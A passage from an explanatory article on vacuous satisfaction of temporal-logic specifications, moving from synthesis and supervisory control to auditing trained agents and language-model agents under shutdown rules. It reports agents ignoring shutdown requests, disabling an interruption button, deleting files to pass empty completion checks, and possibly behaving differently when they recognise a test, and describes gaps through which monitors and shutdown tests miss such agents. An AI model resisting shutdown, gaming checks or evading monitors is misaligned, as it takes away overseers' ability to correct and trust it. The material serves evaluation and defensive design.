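For the E part, the tool translates the witness formula itself, F G ¬off, into an automaton, and the solver marks one path through the pairs. Each step on this path from a non-accepting pair must lead to a pair with a smaller number, while a step from an accepting pair may lead to a pair with any number. Since the numbers cannot decrease forever, the path must visit accepting pairs infinitely often.

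The always-off machine fails this check. The automaton for F G ¬off waits until the system is on, which never happens, so the waiting pair's only successor is itself, and its number would have to be smaller than itself. The two-state controller passes because a path without requests goes from "waiting, On", numbered 1, to "watching, On", numbered 0, and stays there.

### The two-client arbiter

*Vacuity in synthesis* works through the same kind of arbiter, with requests r₁ and r₂ and grants g₁ and g₂:

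G(r₁ → F g₁) ∧ G(r₂ → F g₂) ∧ G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂)

The smallest machine the tool finds has two states, each granting access to a different client. It satisfies the stronger formulas G F g₁ and G F g₂, so both requests are idle. The witness formulas are therefore F G ¬g₁ and F G ¬g₂, each meaning that one client eventually stops receiving grants.

With these added, the tool returns another two-state machine. It starts by granting access to client 2 and switches when the client without access requests it. One witness is the run in which client 1 never makes a request and so never gets a grant. The other is the run in which client 1 makes a request at the start and client 2 never does, so the machine switches to client 1 and stays there.

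This machine satisfies the specification non-vacuously, but it grants access to client 2 even when there are no requests. Further rounds of synthesis, with a limit of four states, produced an arbiter that eventually stops granting access to either client if no requests come. A run without requests is then a witness for both formulas.

### Shutdown controllers with a single witness

The same method excludes the always-off machine for the shutdown draft, but it still allows several controllers. No one-state machine qualifies, because it would be either always on or always off. A two-state machine needs one on state and one off state. While on, it must stay on if there is no request, to provide the witness, and turn off if there is one. The draft does not restrict what the machine does while off. If we distinguish machines only by their off signal, seven qualify, and only one of them starts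 on and stays off after a request.

One of the other six starts in the off state and treats the shutdown button as a switch:

{off}, {off, req}, {work}, {work}, …

The request at step 1 starts the machine. The trace satisfies the draft because off is true when the request arrives, and it is an interesting witness because the system then stays on forever. A second request would turn the machine off again.

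With more states, the witness can be as contrived as the designer's luck allows. Suppose the machine starts off and begins working only if the operator requests a shutdown at steps 0 and 1 but not at step 2:

{off, req}, {off, req}, {off}, {work}, {work}, …

Any other beginning to the input, or any later request, leaves the machine off forever. Exactly one input sequence therefore keeps it on. This is enough for the method, but no operator would get any work out of the machine.

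Adding ¬off W req to the specification excludes both machines, because they are off before any request. But some demands for additional witnesses cannot be expressed in LTL. An example for a system with a restart button is AG EF work, which requires that from every reachable state some inputs lead back to work. *Bounded Synthesis for Streett, Rabin, and CTL∗* (Khalimov and Bloem, 2017) extends bounded synthesis to CTL\*, which contains both LTL and CTL, so a tool can enforce such a condition together with the shutdown rule. The condition excludes a machine that can become stuck in its off state, but it accepts one that restarts only after someone enters a thousand-digit code.

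### Ranking systems by their witnesses

*Vacuity in synthesis* chooses among non-vacuous systems by comparing the input sequences that produce witnesses. System M₂ is at least as good as M₁ if every input sequence that produces a given kind of witness in M₁ also produces that kind in M₂. M₂ is strictly less vacuous if it also has at least one more witness.

The tool uses this comparison to improve a machine in rounds. In each round, it runs the old machine and an unknown new one on the same inputs, and requires the new one to satisfy φ, keep every old witness and add another. If no such machine exists within the state limit, the user can stop or raise the limit. Each round adds variables to the problem, and solving time can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

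Some specifications have a best system, meaning one that has every witness that any compliant system has. All best systems for a specification have the same witnesses. The final arbiter is an example, as is a two-state machine for G(r → F g) that grants access after a request and returns to its idle state once the requests stop.

If we replace g with off, this last result works against the operator. The best machine turns off after a request and starts again once the requests stop, so it stays on from some point in every run with finitely many requests. The two-state controller, which turns off permanently after a request, stays on only in the run with no requests. It therefore has fewer witnesses, so the improvement procedure could replace it with the machine that only pauses.

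Other specifications have several incomparable best systems. In an example from the paper, a request at step 0 requires two grants at step 1, and at least one grant is required even without a request. Suppose the grants are a vehicle's brake and its wheel lock. If there is no request at step 0, the vehicle can leave either the brake or the lock off at step 1, but not both. Each choice provides a witness that the other lacks, so the method ranks neither above the other.

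There may also be no best system. The paper's example is (G r) → (F g), which for shutdown becomes (G req) → F off. This means that if the operator holds the button down forever, the system must eventually turn off. One system might turn off after the operator has held the button for ten steps. A system that waits for eleven has an additional witness, the run in which the operator lets go after exactly ten. Waiting for twelve is better still, and so on without end, but each improvement delays shutdown further.

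For both reasons, the formula should include a latch and a deadline before anyone uses the ordering. In the repaired shutdown specification, the requests fully determine when a Moore machine is off, so the procedure cannot replace a permanent shutdown with a pause. But a machine that works at step 0 and then only at every millionth step has the same witnesses as one that works at every step until a request.

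### Recovering missing requirements

Bloem, Chockler, Ebrahimi and Strichman took three complete arbiter specifications, removed some requirements, and checked whether non-vacuous synthesis produced systems that satisfied the original specifications. They used this indirect test because no experiment can directly test whether a synthesized system matches what a user wanted.

| Arbiter | Behaviour in the full specification | Rounds needed |
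|---|---|---|
| Next | Grants access one step after a request, and only then | 3 |
| Full | Eventually grants every request and makes no unnecessary grants | 4 |
| Pnueli | Keeps a grant active for as long as the request lasts | 1 |

The method recovered the full behaviour in all three cases. The resulting machines differed from those the tool built from the full specifications, because many machines can satisfy the same formulas.

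*Vacuity in synthesis* stresses that the method is not guaranteed to recover missing requirements in general. The requirements removed in the test mostly prevented unnecessary grants, which the witness formulas also discourage, so the test favoured the method. For shutdown, the missing requirement is more likely to be a latch, and in that case the ordering favours the wrong controllers. The researchers did not study users, because they knew of no industrial engineers who specified real systems for synthesis.

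Synthesis usually takes longer with the extra witnesses. On 164 benchmark specifications with a one-hour limit each, ordinary bounded synthesis solved three realizable problems that the non-vacuous version did not finish.

### Information from the designer

Non-vacuous synthesis needs only the formula and a limit on the number of states. Other methods ask for more and choose differently:

| Method | What the designer adds | How the method chooses |
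|---|---|---|
| Supervisory control | A model of the machine, the events that can be blocked, and the states that count as completed | Blocks as little as possible |
| Shielding | An agent that already chooses actions | Changes as few actions as possible |
| Maximum realizability | Desirable but optional requirements | Satisfies them as far as possible |
| Synthesis from examples | A few short runs | Generalises the runs |

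### Supervisors that block as little as possible

Ramadge and Wonham founded supervisory control theory in the 1980s. The theory starts with a plant, a model of everything the uncontrolled machine can do. A supervisor is a program that can disable some of the plant's events, called controllable events, but not others, such as a person pressing a button. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) describes the goal as a supervisor that is safe, controllable, nonblocking and maximally permissive. Nonblocking means the plant can always reach a state the designer has marked as completed. Maximally permissive means the supervisor disables only what it must to meet the requirements.

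A plant for shutdown might have four states, with these events:

- start takes it from Ready to Working, and finish takes it back.
- request takes it from Ready or Working to Asked.
- halt takes it from Asked to Off.
- resume takes it from Asked back to Working.

The supervisor can disable start, halt and resume. If the rule forbids work after a request, the supervisor has to disable resume. A supervisor that also disabled start would follow the rule, but the plant would never do any work. Maximal permissiveness excludes this supervisor because disabling start is unnecessary.

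*Compositional and Abstraction-Based Approach for Synthesis of Edit Functions for Opacity Enforcement* (2019) summarises the standard algorithm, which repeatedly removes states from which the plant cannot reach a marked state and states from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed one. The result therefore depends heavily on which states are marked. If the designer marks only Ready, because a job is complete there, and resume is disabled, neither Asked nor Off can lead to Ready, so the algorithm removes both. Since request is uncontrollable, it then removes Ready and Working as well, and no supervisor remains. Marking Off as well as Ready solves the problem.

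The supervisor can only disable events, so it can permit the plant to work or halt but cannot make it do either. In the example, the plant could remain in Asked forever without breaking any rule. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) adds forcible events, which a supervisor can bring about, and gives an algorithm for the most permissive supervisor of this kind. In a shutdown system, halt should be a forcible event.

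Processes that terminate have a unique most permissive supervisor, but Majumdar and Schmuck (2020) note in *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* that one may not exist for processes that run forever. For example, a shutdown rule may require the system to halt after a request but set no deadline. One supervisor could allow one more job before the halt, another could allow two, and each higher limit is more permissive. A supervisor with no limit would permit a run that never halts, so no valid supervisor is the most permissive.

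A simple translation of a non-terminating plant into reactive synthesis would again let the supervisor win by making the assumptions false. Majumdar and Schmuck avoid this by translating the task into an obliging game, which enforces the non-conflicting condition from the section on assumptions. Their translation allows the use of existing synthesis techniques, whereas they know of no implementation of Thistle's earlier general algorithm (1995).

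### Shields that interfere as little as possible

A shield that interferes as little as possible replaces an agent's action only if that action would make a violation unavoidable. The designer doesn't have to specify useful work, because the agent provides it. An agent that works well until a request arrives therefore still does so under the shield.

Minimal interference also preserves the agent's faults. If the agent is always off, it never breaks the shutdown rule, so the shield never intervenes. If the agent never wants to stop and the rule has a two-step deadline, the shield waits until the last permitted moment and then turns the agent off for a single step:

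{work}, {work, req}, {work}, {off}, {work}, …

The shield needs a latch to keep the agent off. It also needs the deadline, because no single action makes a violation of G(req → F off) unavoidable. A shield that blocked only such actions would never intervene, so the agent could postpone its shutdown forever.

### Soft requirements

Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu (2018), in *Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, divide a specification into hard requirements, which the system must meet, and soft ones, which it should meet as far as possible. A soft requirement has the form G φ, where φ is a safety formula, and a system can satisfy it at three levels:

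1. φ holds at every step of every run.
2. In every run, φ holds at every step from some point on.
3. In every run, φ holds infinitely often.

In one example, a robot guide should never enter the staff office, but it has to visit a special exhibition whose key is kept there. A strategy that enters the office once reaches the second level and ranks above one that keeps going back. The method extends bounded synthesis with a solver that searches for the highest achievable value.

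For shutdown, the obvious soft requirement is G work, but it is useless with a permanent shutdown. A single request ends all work, so a good controller reaches none of the three levels, just like the always-off machine. The designer can instead use G(work ∨ seen), where seen is true once a request has come at an earlier step. Suppose the hard requirements define seen, forbid work while off, and demand a permanent shutdown one step after a request. The results are then more informative:

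| System | Level of G(work ∨ seen) |
|---|---|
| Works until a request | 1 |
| Off for 100 steps, then works until a request | 2 |
| Works at every other step until a request | 3 |
| Always off | None |

The tool would choose the system in the first row. If regular maintenance pauses were a hard requirement, the third level would be the best achievable level, and a machine that worked one step in a million would also reach it.

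The shutdown rule should stay among the hard requirements. Suppose a designer makes both G work and G(req → X off) soft, and keeps only the ban on working while off as a hard requirement. By default, Dimitrova and colleagues prefer satisfying every soft requirement to some extent over satisfying one completely and another not at all. If the operator holds the button down, an obedient system stops working, so it satisfies the shutdown rule completely and G work not at all. A system that ignores the operator and alternates between work and off satisfies both soft requirements infinitely often, so it scores higher.

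Dimitrova and colleagues also describe the opposite order, which gives priority to satisfying some requirement completely. That order gives the same score to a system that always obeys and one that always works. They say that the right order depends on the application, and they let the user supply priorities, weights or acceptable relaxations.

### Example runs

Balachander and colleagues ask the designer for a few short example runs in addition to the formula. They argue that examples are easier to write than complete solutions because the designer chooses the inputs as well as the outputs, and so doesn't have to consider everything the environment might do.

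From the original formula and just two runs, the algorithm produced an arbiter like one that a person would write by hand. In the first run, neither client requests or receives a grant at the first step, then client 1 requests and receives one, and then client 2 does the same. That first step alone excludes the machine that serves the clients in turn regardless of requests. In the second run, both clients make requests at once, and the arbiter serves client 1 first and client 2 at the next step.

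The algorithm first merges situations in the examples that it can treat alike, as long as some system can still satisfy the formula. The resulting machine has no response specified for some inputs, so the algorithm then fills these gaps, reusing earlier decisions where possible. Adding the examples to the formula and running an ordinary synthesis tool often gives a more complex machine that follows the examples without generalising from them.

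Balachander and colleagues prove that, for any machine that satisfies the formula, the algorithm can reconstruct the machine's behaviour from some set of examples whose size is polynomial in that of the machine. The theorem does not specify which examples a designer should write. The algorithm's worst-case running time is doubly exponential, as for ordinary LTL synthesis.

Their machines are Mealy machines, so a designer could add this run, with a shutdown in the same step as the request, to the shutdown draft:

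{work}, {work}, {off, req}, {off}

The run excludes every machine that starts in the off state, including the one that turns on when the shutdown button is pressed, and any machine that is off only while the operator holds the button down. A machine that restarts two steps after the request is still consistent with the run and satisfies the draft. The learning phase may happen to produce a permanent shutdown, but only a latch in the formula, requiring the machine to stay off once it has shut down, guarantees one.

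Non-vacuous synthesis in effect generates its examples from the formula, and no one checks whether they are desirable. Balachander and colleagues suggest combining the methods by showing the generated examples to the user for approval. An engineer who saw the trace {off}, {off, req}, {work}, {work}, … would probably reject it, because the machine starts working when someone asks it to shut down.

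## Checking trained policies and AI agents

A synthesis tool returns a finite machine, which a model checker can examine completely. Training instead produces a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each situation, often partly at random. If the policy is a large neural network, engineers usually have no model of it to check. The same policy may shut down in one run and keep working in the next, so engineers report a satisfaction probability, the chance that a run satisfies the formula.

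A high satisfaction probability can be vacuous, just as a proof can. Suppose an agent runs for 100 episodes under the shutdown draft, G(req → F off). In 80 episodes nobody requests a shutdown, in 15 the agent turns off after a request, and in 5 it ignores one. The agent satisfies the draft in 95% of episodes but ignores a quarter of the requests.

### How often a part of the formula matters

Lorenzo Bacchiani's preprint *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, from September 2026, extends the vacuity check to trained policies. It uses environments with few states and a fixed number of steps, so that it can compute probabilities exactly. As in the ordinary check, it makes one part of the formula as hard to satisfy as possible. It then computes a conditional vacuity score:

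V = P(the stronger formula also holds | the original formula holds)

If V is 1, the part never matters in a successful run, and if V is 0, it matters in every successful run. V is undefined for a policy that never satisfies the formula.

In the example, the stronger formula for off, G ¬req, holds in 80 of the 95 successful episodes, so the score for off is 0.84. The stronger formula for req, G F off, means that the system is off at the last step of a finite run. If the agent stays off after obeying, this formula holds in 15 of the 95 episodes, so the score for req is 0.16. An agent that is always off has a score of 1 for req.

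The score can also detect systems that pass the ordinary check because of a single unusual run, such as the machine that works only after its manufacturer enters a code. If the manufacturer enters the code in one episode in a thousand, the score for req is at least 0.999.

A high score may be due to the environment rather than the policy. In the example, off has a high score mainly because the operator rarely asked for a shutdown. Bacchiani therefore computes an environmental floor, the lowest score that any policy can reach while satisfying the formula with at least a chosen probability. If a policy's score is at the floor, the environment explains the vacuity, but if it is higher, some other policy would have made the clause matter more often.

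At least for shutdown, the floor should not be used as a target. Suppose the operator presses the button only after a warning, and a fault occurs in 20% of runs. The silent controller never warns, so no run contains a press and its score for off is 1. The honest controller scores 0.8. A controller that gives a false warning at the start of every run scores 0, because every run then contains a press and a shutdown. This controller sets the floor but does no useful work.

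A further comparison reduces this problem. It takes the learned policies whose satisfaction probability is within 0.02 of that of the policy under test and whose task reward is within 5% of the range of task rewards, and subtracts their average score from the score of the policy under test. If the reward depends on work, the controller with the false warnings would earn much less than the honest one, so the two would not be in the same group.

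### The FrozenLake reset clause

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* finds one clear case in which training itself affects vacuity. FrozenLake is a standard test environment in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal and has to avoid holes. Here it also contains an optional square, act, which creates a duty to visit another square, reset:

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

Two routes of eight moves each satisfy the formula and earn the same task reward. One visits act and later reset, while the other never visits act, so the reset clause matters only on the first. Since the first route exists, the environmental floor for reset is 0.

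The experiment trained policies with three kinds of reward, using 50 random seeds for each:

| Reward | Mean excess vacuity of reset | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 |
| Sparse: one payment at the end if the formula holds | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 |
| Shaped: the sparse reward plus payments for progress | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 |

Policies trained with the sparse reward avoided the reset duty more often than comparable policies, and those trained with the shaped reward avoided it less often. But the two rewards have the same best policies. The shaped reward adds Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) at each step, where Φ measures progress toward satisfying the formula. Over a whole run, these terms cancel except for the first and last values of Φ. The last value depends only on whether the run satisfied the formula, so the expected total is c +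 k·P(satisfied), with constants c and k > 0. The difference in vacuity must therefore come from which of the equally good policies the learning process reaches.

The result persisted when Bacchiani changed the size of the rewards, the learning rate and the learning algorithm. But it comes from a single environment, so it shows that the type of reward can affect vacuity, not that sparse rewards usually increase it.

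The cause was different in other environments. In Taxi, where an agent picks up and delivers a passenger, every trained policy avoided the situation that would have required a maintenance visit, regardless of which reward was used in training. In a grid with ordered colours and bombs, training with the task reward or the sparse reward produced no policy that satisfied the requirement in 28 seeds, while the shaped reward produced one every time.

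*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* recommends choosing the policy that exercises the clause when two policies are otherwise equally good. It also recommends tests that force the trigger. For shutdown, the first recommendation is risky if the agent can influence the request, because it favours agents that provoke requests. Forcing the trigger doesn't have this drawback.

### Weakening a clause and retraining

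*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* proves that weakening a clause, training again and comparing the policies may not reveal whether the clause influenced training. Suppose every run that satisfies the original formula also satisfies the weakened one, and some policy satisfies the original with probability 1. Then this policy also satisfies the weakened formula with probability 1, so it is optimal for both formulas, under both the sparse reward and the shaped one.

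In FrozenLake, the route that avoids `act` satisfies the formula with or without the `reset` clause. If both training runs end on this route, the clause may still have excluded other policies. If one run instead ends on the route through `reset`, the difference may be due to chance, because both routes are optimal under both formulas.

Some weakened formulas are useless for reasons that don't depend on this theorem. In the shutdown draft, replacing req with false or off with true weakens the formula the most, but either replacement makes the whole formula always true. Retraining would then reward every policy equally, so the experiment couldn't distinguish removing req from removing off.

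Bacchiani screened 173 published specifications for such defects: 149 formulas from the DeepLTL system and 24 tasks for reward machines, which are automata that output rewards. The specifications contain 4,526 places where a part could be weakened. At 3,482 of these, weakening that part conflicted with weakening another, and 631 places, or 14%, passed all the syntactic checks. This part of the study involved no training, so these figures measure how often the usual experiment is badly designed, not how often clauses fail to influence training.

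A better experiment compares mutually exclusive objectives. In FrozenLake, one group of policies had to visit "act" and another had to avoid it, with the same task reward. The policies learned their group's objective in all 50 seeds per group, and the two groups differed clearly in the squares they visited. A shutdown experiment could reward one agent for turning off after a request and another for staying on. But an episode without a request satisfies both objectives, so every training episode would need to include a request.

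### A gridworld where accepting an interruption counts as failure

The paper also tests a small shutdown problem from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). Leike, Martic and colleagues designed it to study safe interruptibility, which is the question of how to build agents that neither seek nor avoid interruptions. An agent has to walk through a narrow corridor to a goal. On the way it must cross a tile that has a 50% chance of interrupting the agent and holding it there until the episode ends. A button off the direct route disables the interruption.

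The agent loses 1 point per step, gains 50 at the goal, and has at most 100 steps. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the environment with language-model agents, reports that the direct route takes 8 steps and the route past the button takes 12. The direct route therefore earns 42 points without an interruption and −100 with one, an average of −29. The route past the button always earns 38, so an agent that maximises reward presses the button.

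*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* uses the formula

F goal ∧ G ¬button_pressed

Policies trained only on the task reward pressed the button in 47 of 50 seeds and had a satisfaction probability of 0. Policies trained on the formula, with either the sparse or the shaped reward, never pressed it in any of the 50 seeds run for each reward. Their satisfaction probability was 0.5, which the paper describes as the maximum.

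The gridworld's rules explain this ceiling. An agent that leaves the button alone has to cross the tile, and in half the episodes the tile holds it until the end, so it never reaches the goal and F goal is false. Accepting an interruption therefore violates the formula, although it is what the designers wanted the agent to do. The other half of the episodes succeed only because no interruption happens.

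Other papers that use this environment treat the interruption differently. Leike and colleagues judge the agent only on episodes without an interruption, where the direct route scores 42 and the route past the button scores 38. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) defines safe behaviour as being indifferent to interruptions, without disabling or avoiding the off-switch.

The formula has the same fault as the shutdown specification that demanded work even after a request, and the same kind of repair works. The agent should have to reach the goal only if nothing interrupts it:

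((G ¬interrupted) → F goal) ∧ G ¬button_pressed

The direct route satisfies this requirement with probability 1, and pressing the button still violates it. Staying in place also violates it, because the agent is then neither interrupted nor at the goal.

The ceiling affects the agent's incentives as well as the reported results. Under the original formula, an agent that found a way to avoid the interruption without pressing the button would raise its chance of a reward from 0.5 to 1. In this grid the button is the only way to avoid it, so banning the press is enough. In a richer environment, the formula would give the agent a reason to look for a method the ban doesn't cover. The repaired formula removes that reason because it counts an interrupted run as a success.

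The repair can create the opposite incentive in other environments. If every step onto the tile brought a new 50% chance of interruption, an agent could satisfy the repaired formula by stepping on and off until it was interrupted. Indifference depends on what the agent would do in different circumstances, so a formula about single runs can only approximate it. Leike and colleagues say their own score is also imperfect, since it can fail if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted.

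The vacuity score would not have revealed the problem. Replacing button_pressed with true makes the ban impossible to satisfy and the whole formula false, so this part scores 0 for any policy that ever succeeds. The useful warning sign was the maximum satisfaction probability of 0.5. A maximum below 1 shows that some runs violate the formula whatever the agent does, and someone then has to check whether those runs are real failures.

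### Monitoring language-model agents

The exact calculations in these experiments require a small environment. For larger systems, Bacchiani suggests estimating the satisfaction probability and the vacuity score from sampled runs. The environmental floor and the groups of comparable policies would also need approximations, so the results would be statistical estimates.

For agents built on language models, engineers often have only a log of what the agent did. A runtime monitor checks this log against temporal rules while the agent works. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor for agents that use skills, which are packages of instructions and tools, often from other companies. A skill's documentation may require, for example, that the agent validate a file before using it.

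VIGIL converts the agent's tool calls into a sequence of events with named arguments and results. A language model then translates the written rules into a small policy language, and a solver checks each rule against the events. The solver's result doesn't depend on the agent's own account of what it did. If a proposed call would break a rule, the monitor can block it and identify the event responsible.

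The language has forms for common temporal rules. Approval is a precedence rule, which requires an earlier approval for each action in the log. Shutdown is a response rule, which requires a later shutdown for each shutdown request in the log. If the log contains no request, the monitor returns "safe", just as it does when the agent obeyed one.

VIGIL partly warns of this by reporting a rule as unsupported if the translation step can't connect it to anything in the run. But a trigger may combine facts that each occur somewhere in the run but never together. The translation then succeeds, no event matches the trigger, and the rule holds vacuously. A simple addition would be to report how many events triggered each rule.

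To check a shutdown rule with VIGIL, someone would have to add the operator's requests to its log, which contains only the agent's tool calls. The monitor also checks for unfinished duties only when the run ends, which is too late for an agent that refuses to stop. It can intervene earlier if the rule instead prohibits tool calls after a shutdown request until a restart, because the first such call breaks the rule and the monitor can block it.

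Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule. VIGIL found 69 of the 72 and raised 8 false alarms, for a recall of 95.8% and a precision of 89.6%. A language model that read the whole log found 48. In 216 runs with published skills, VIGIL raised 44 alerts, of which 34 were real violations. In one of these violations, the documentation required the agent to stop immediately if a command-line program was missing or outdated. The agent's version check didn't confirm a suitable version, but the agent ran the commands anyway.

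These results measure how well the monitor finds violations, but provide little information about vacuity. For part of the test set, Li and colleagues used a language model to select runs that seemed relevant to a rule, which removed many runs where the rule had no role. Nobody filters runs this way in ordinary use. The monitor also checks only what appears in the log. It missed a violation in which a script wrote an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file, because both actions happened inside the script.

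### Completion checks that pass when there is nothing to check

The harness that runs an agent often tests the result to determine whether a task is complete. *Bounded Loops* calls such a test vacuous if it passes when the result is missing or empty. An agent can pass a vacuous test on its first attempt by deleting the file it should have repaired.

One of the paper's examples is a set of accounts that don't balance. The test required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty file meets both conditions, since 0 equals 0 and there is no transaction without a category. The instructions prohibited the agent from deleting rows, but the test didn't check for deletions.

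Another test was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It built its search pattern from a list of known law reports, then looked up each citation it found. An invented citation to a report outside the list didn't match the pattern, so the test passed the document without checking that citation.

The paper reports 47 vacuous tests in its authors' own catalogue, in code that had already passed review and shipped. This count describes only their tests and isn't an estimate for other software, but it shows that people who know about the problem can still overlook it. Each condition in the accounts test is correct by itself, and the fault becomes apparent only when one considers an empty file.

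A shutdown check can easily pass without testing anything. "No process started by the agent is still running" holds if the list of processes is empty, and the list may be empty because the command that reads it failed. *Bounded Loops* recommends first checking that the thing being tested exists. The verifier could confirm that the list contained the agent's process before the shutdown request and no longer contains it afterwards.

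The paper describes a related fault called self-attestation, in which the object under test supplies the answer. A harness would have this fault if it set `off` to true because the agent replied "I have shut down". An existence check doesn't help, because the reply exists. The harness needs information that the agent can't control, such as the operating system's record.

Testers may also need to check that the agent ran at all. In one case, a loop correctly stopped after using up all its attempts, but the agent had never done anything because a missing setting made its program exit with empty output. A shutdown test with the same fault could send requests to a program that isn't running and record that the agent obeyed every one.

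### Inserting a shutdown request into a task

Logs from normal operation may contain few shutdown requests or none. In the October 2026 study discussed earlier, Biyani and colleagues solve this by cutting a recorded task short and inserting a request at that point. Every test therefore contains a request, so the vacuity score for off is 0 by design. The method approximates obedience under intervention, since it imposes requests at moments when no operator would have made one.

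The study tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (repairing software), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions with developers). Six wordings of the signed request and ten positions per task brought the total to 63,000 planned tests.

Overall non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat, but rates varied widely with the model and with the wording and timing of the request. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 27.5% of requests that cited a production incident and 2.3% of those that said the task had been cancelled. Its rate also fell from 21.6% for requests near the start of a task to 2.9% for those near the end, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. A test that used one wording at one point in the task could easily have missed most of the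 failures.

Non-compliance is also not the opposite of stopping. Biyani and colleagues count a response as non-compliant if the model defers, rejects the request or tries to continue the task. Some responses do none of these and don't stop either, for example because they are empty or malformed. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench in percent:

| Model | Stopped | Non-compliant | Neither |
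|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.9 | 11.7 | 14.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5 | 8.5 | 20.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.1 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 99.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Fable 5 | 93.9 | 0.0 | 6.1 |

Fable 5 had the lowest rate of non-compliance but stopped less often than four other models. If the requirement were to be off at the next step, the responses in the last column would be violations. Some of them may reflect trouble with the required format rather than unwillingness to stop, but in an emergency the agent would still be running.

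In a smaller set of tests without the signature, non-compliance on Terminal-Bench rose to 47.5% for Qwen and 23.0% for Fable 5. Even with a valid signature, the models did not always comply. In 60.8% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses, the harness had already confirmed that the request was genuine.

A model that stops whenever it can would get a perfect score in the main tests. To detect this, testers can check whether it also stops without a genuine request. In Biyani and colleagues' tests with planted requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped, and Grok 4.6 stopped in 15 of 32 cases. Without signatures, DeepSeek was the only model that complied with more than 90% of genuine Terminal-Bench requests and stopped for fewer than 20% of planted ones.

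### What a finite set of tests can show

A single run can prove that part of a requirement matters. For example, a run in which the agent works until a request and then turns off is an interesting witness. A single run can also disprove a requirement with a deadline, but not G(req → F off), which sets no deadline. In the benchmark tests, Biyani and colleagues allow the model one response, plus another after it verifies the signature, so their results show only whether the model obeys promptly.

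No number of successful runs proves that an agent always obeys. If n independent tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Fable 5 had no non-compliant responses in 3,000 tests on Terminal-Bench, which would put its rate below about 0.1% if the tests were independent. But the tests used only 50 tasks, and responses to the same task may be similar. Counting each task as a single test raises the limit to about 5.8%. Both limits apply only to tasks and requests like those in the sample.

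The agent may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average estimate was 0.975 for Terminal-Bench and 0.788 for SWE-chat, compared with 0.807 for a set of real deployment transcripts. The SWE-chat developer sessions were therefore harder for these two models to recognise as tests, but the estimates don't show whether the tested models recognised them.

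The table compares an audit of normal runs that uses both the satisfaction probability and the vacuity scores, a monitor that reports only violations, and tests that insert a request. The entries for the agent that obeys only in tests are based on the assumption that operators make some requests in normal use.

| System | Audit of normal runs | Runtime monitor | Inserted request |
|---|---|---|---|
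| Always off | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Would ignore requests, but none comes | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Cuts the button's line | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Never warns the operator | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Obeys only when it recognises a test | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Off, with a helper program running | Missed | Missed | Missed |

In the second, third and fourth rows, the audit flags the system because no run contains a request. A good system would get the same score if its operator was satisfied and never made a request.

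Tests that insert shutdown requests directly into the model's context bypass the button, so they can't detect a cut line. They also can't detect a silent agent, because the inserted requests don't depend on the operator's decision. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would count as fully compliant. They propose tests in which the agent can influence whether and when a request arrives, such as tests that place the shutdown mechanism inside the task environment, where the agent could tamper with it.
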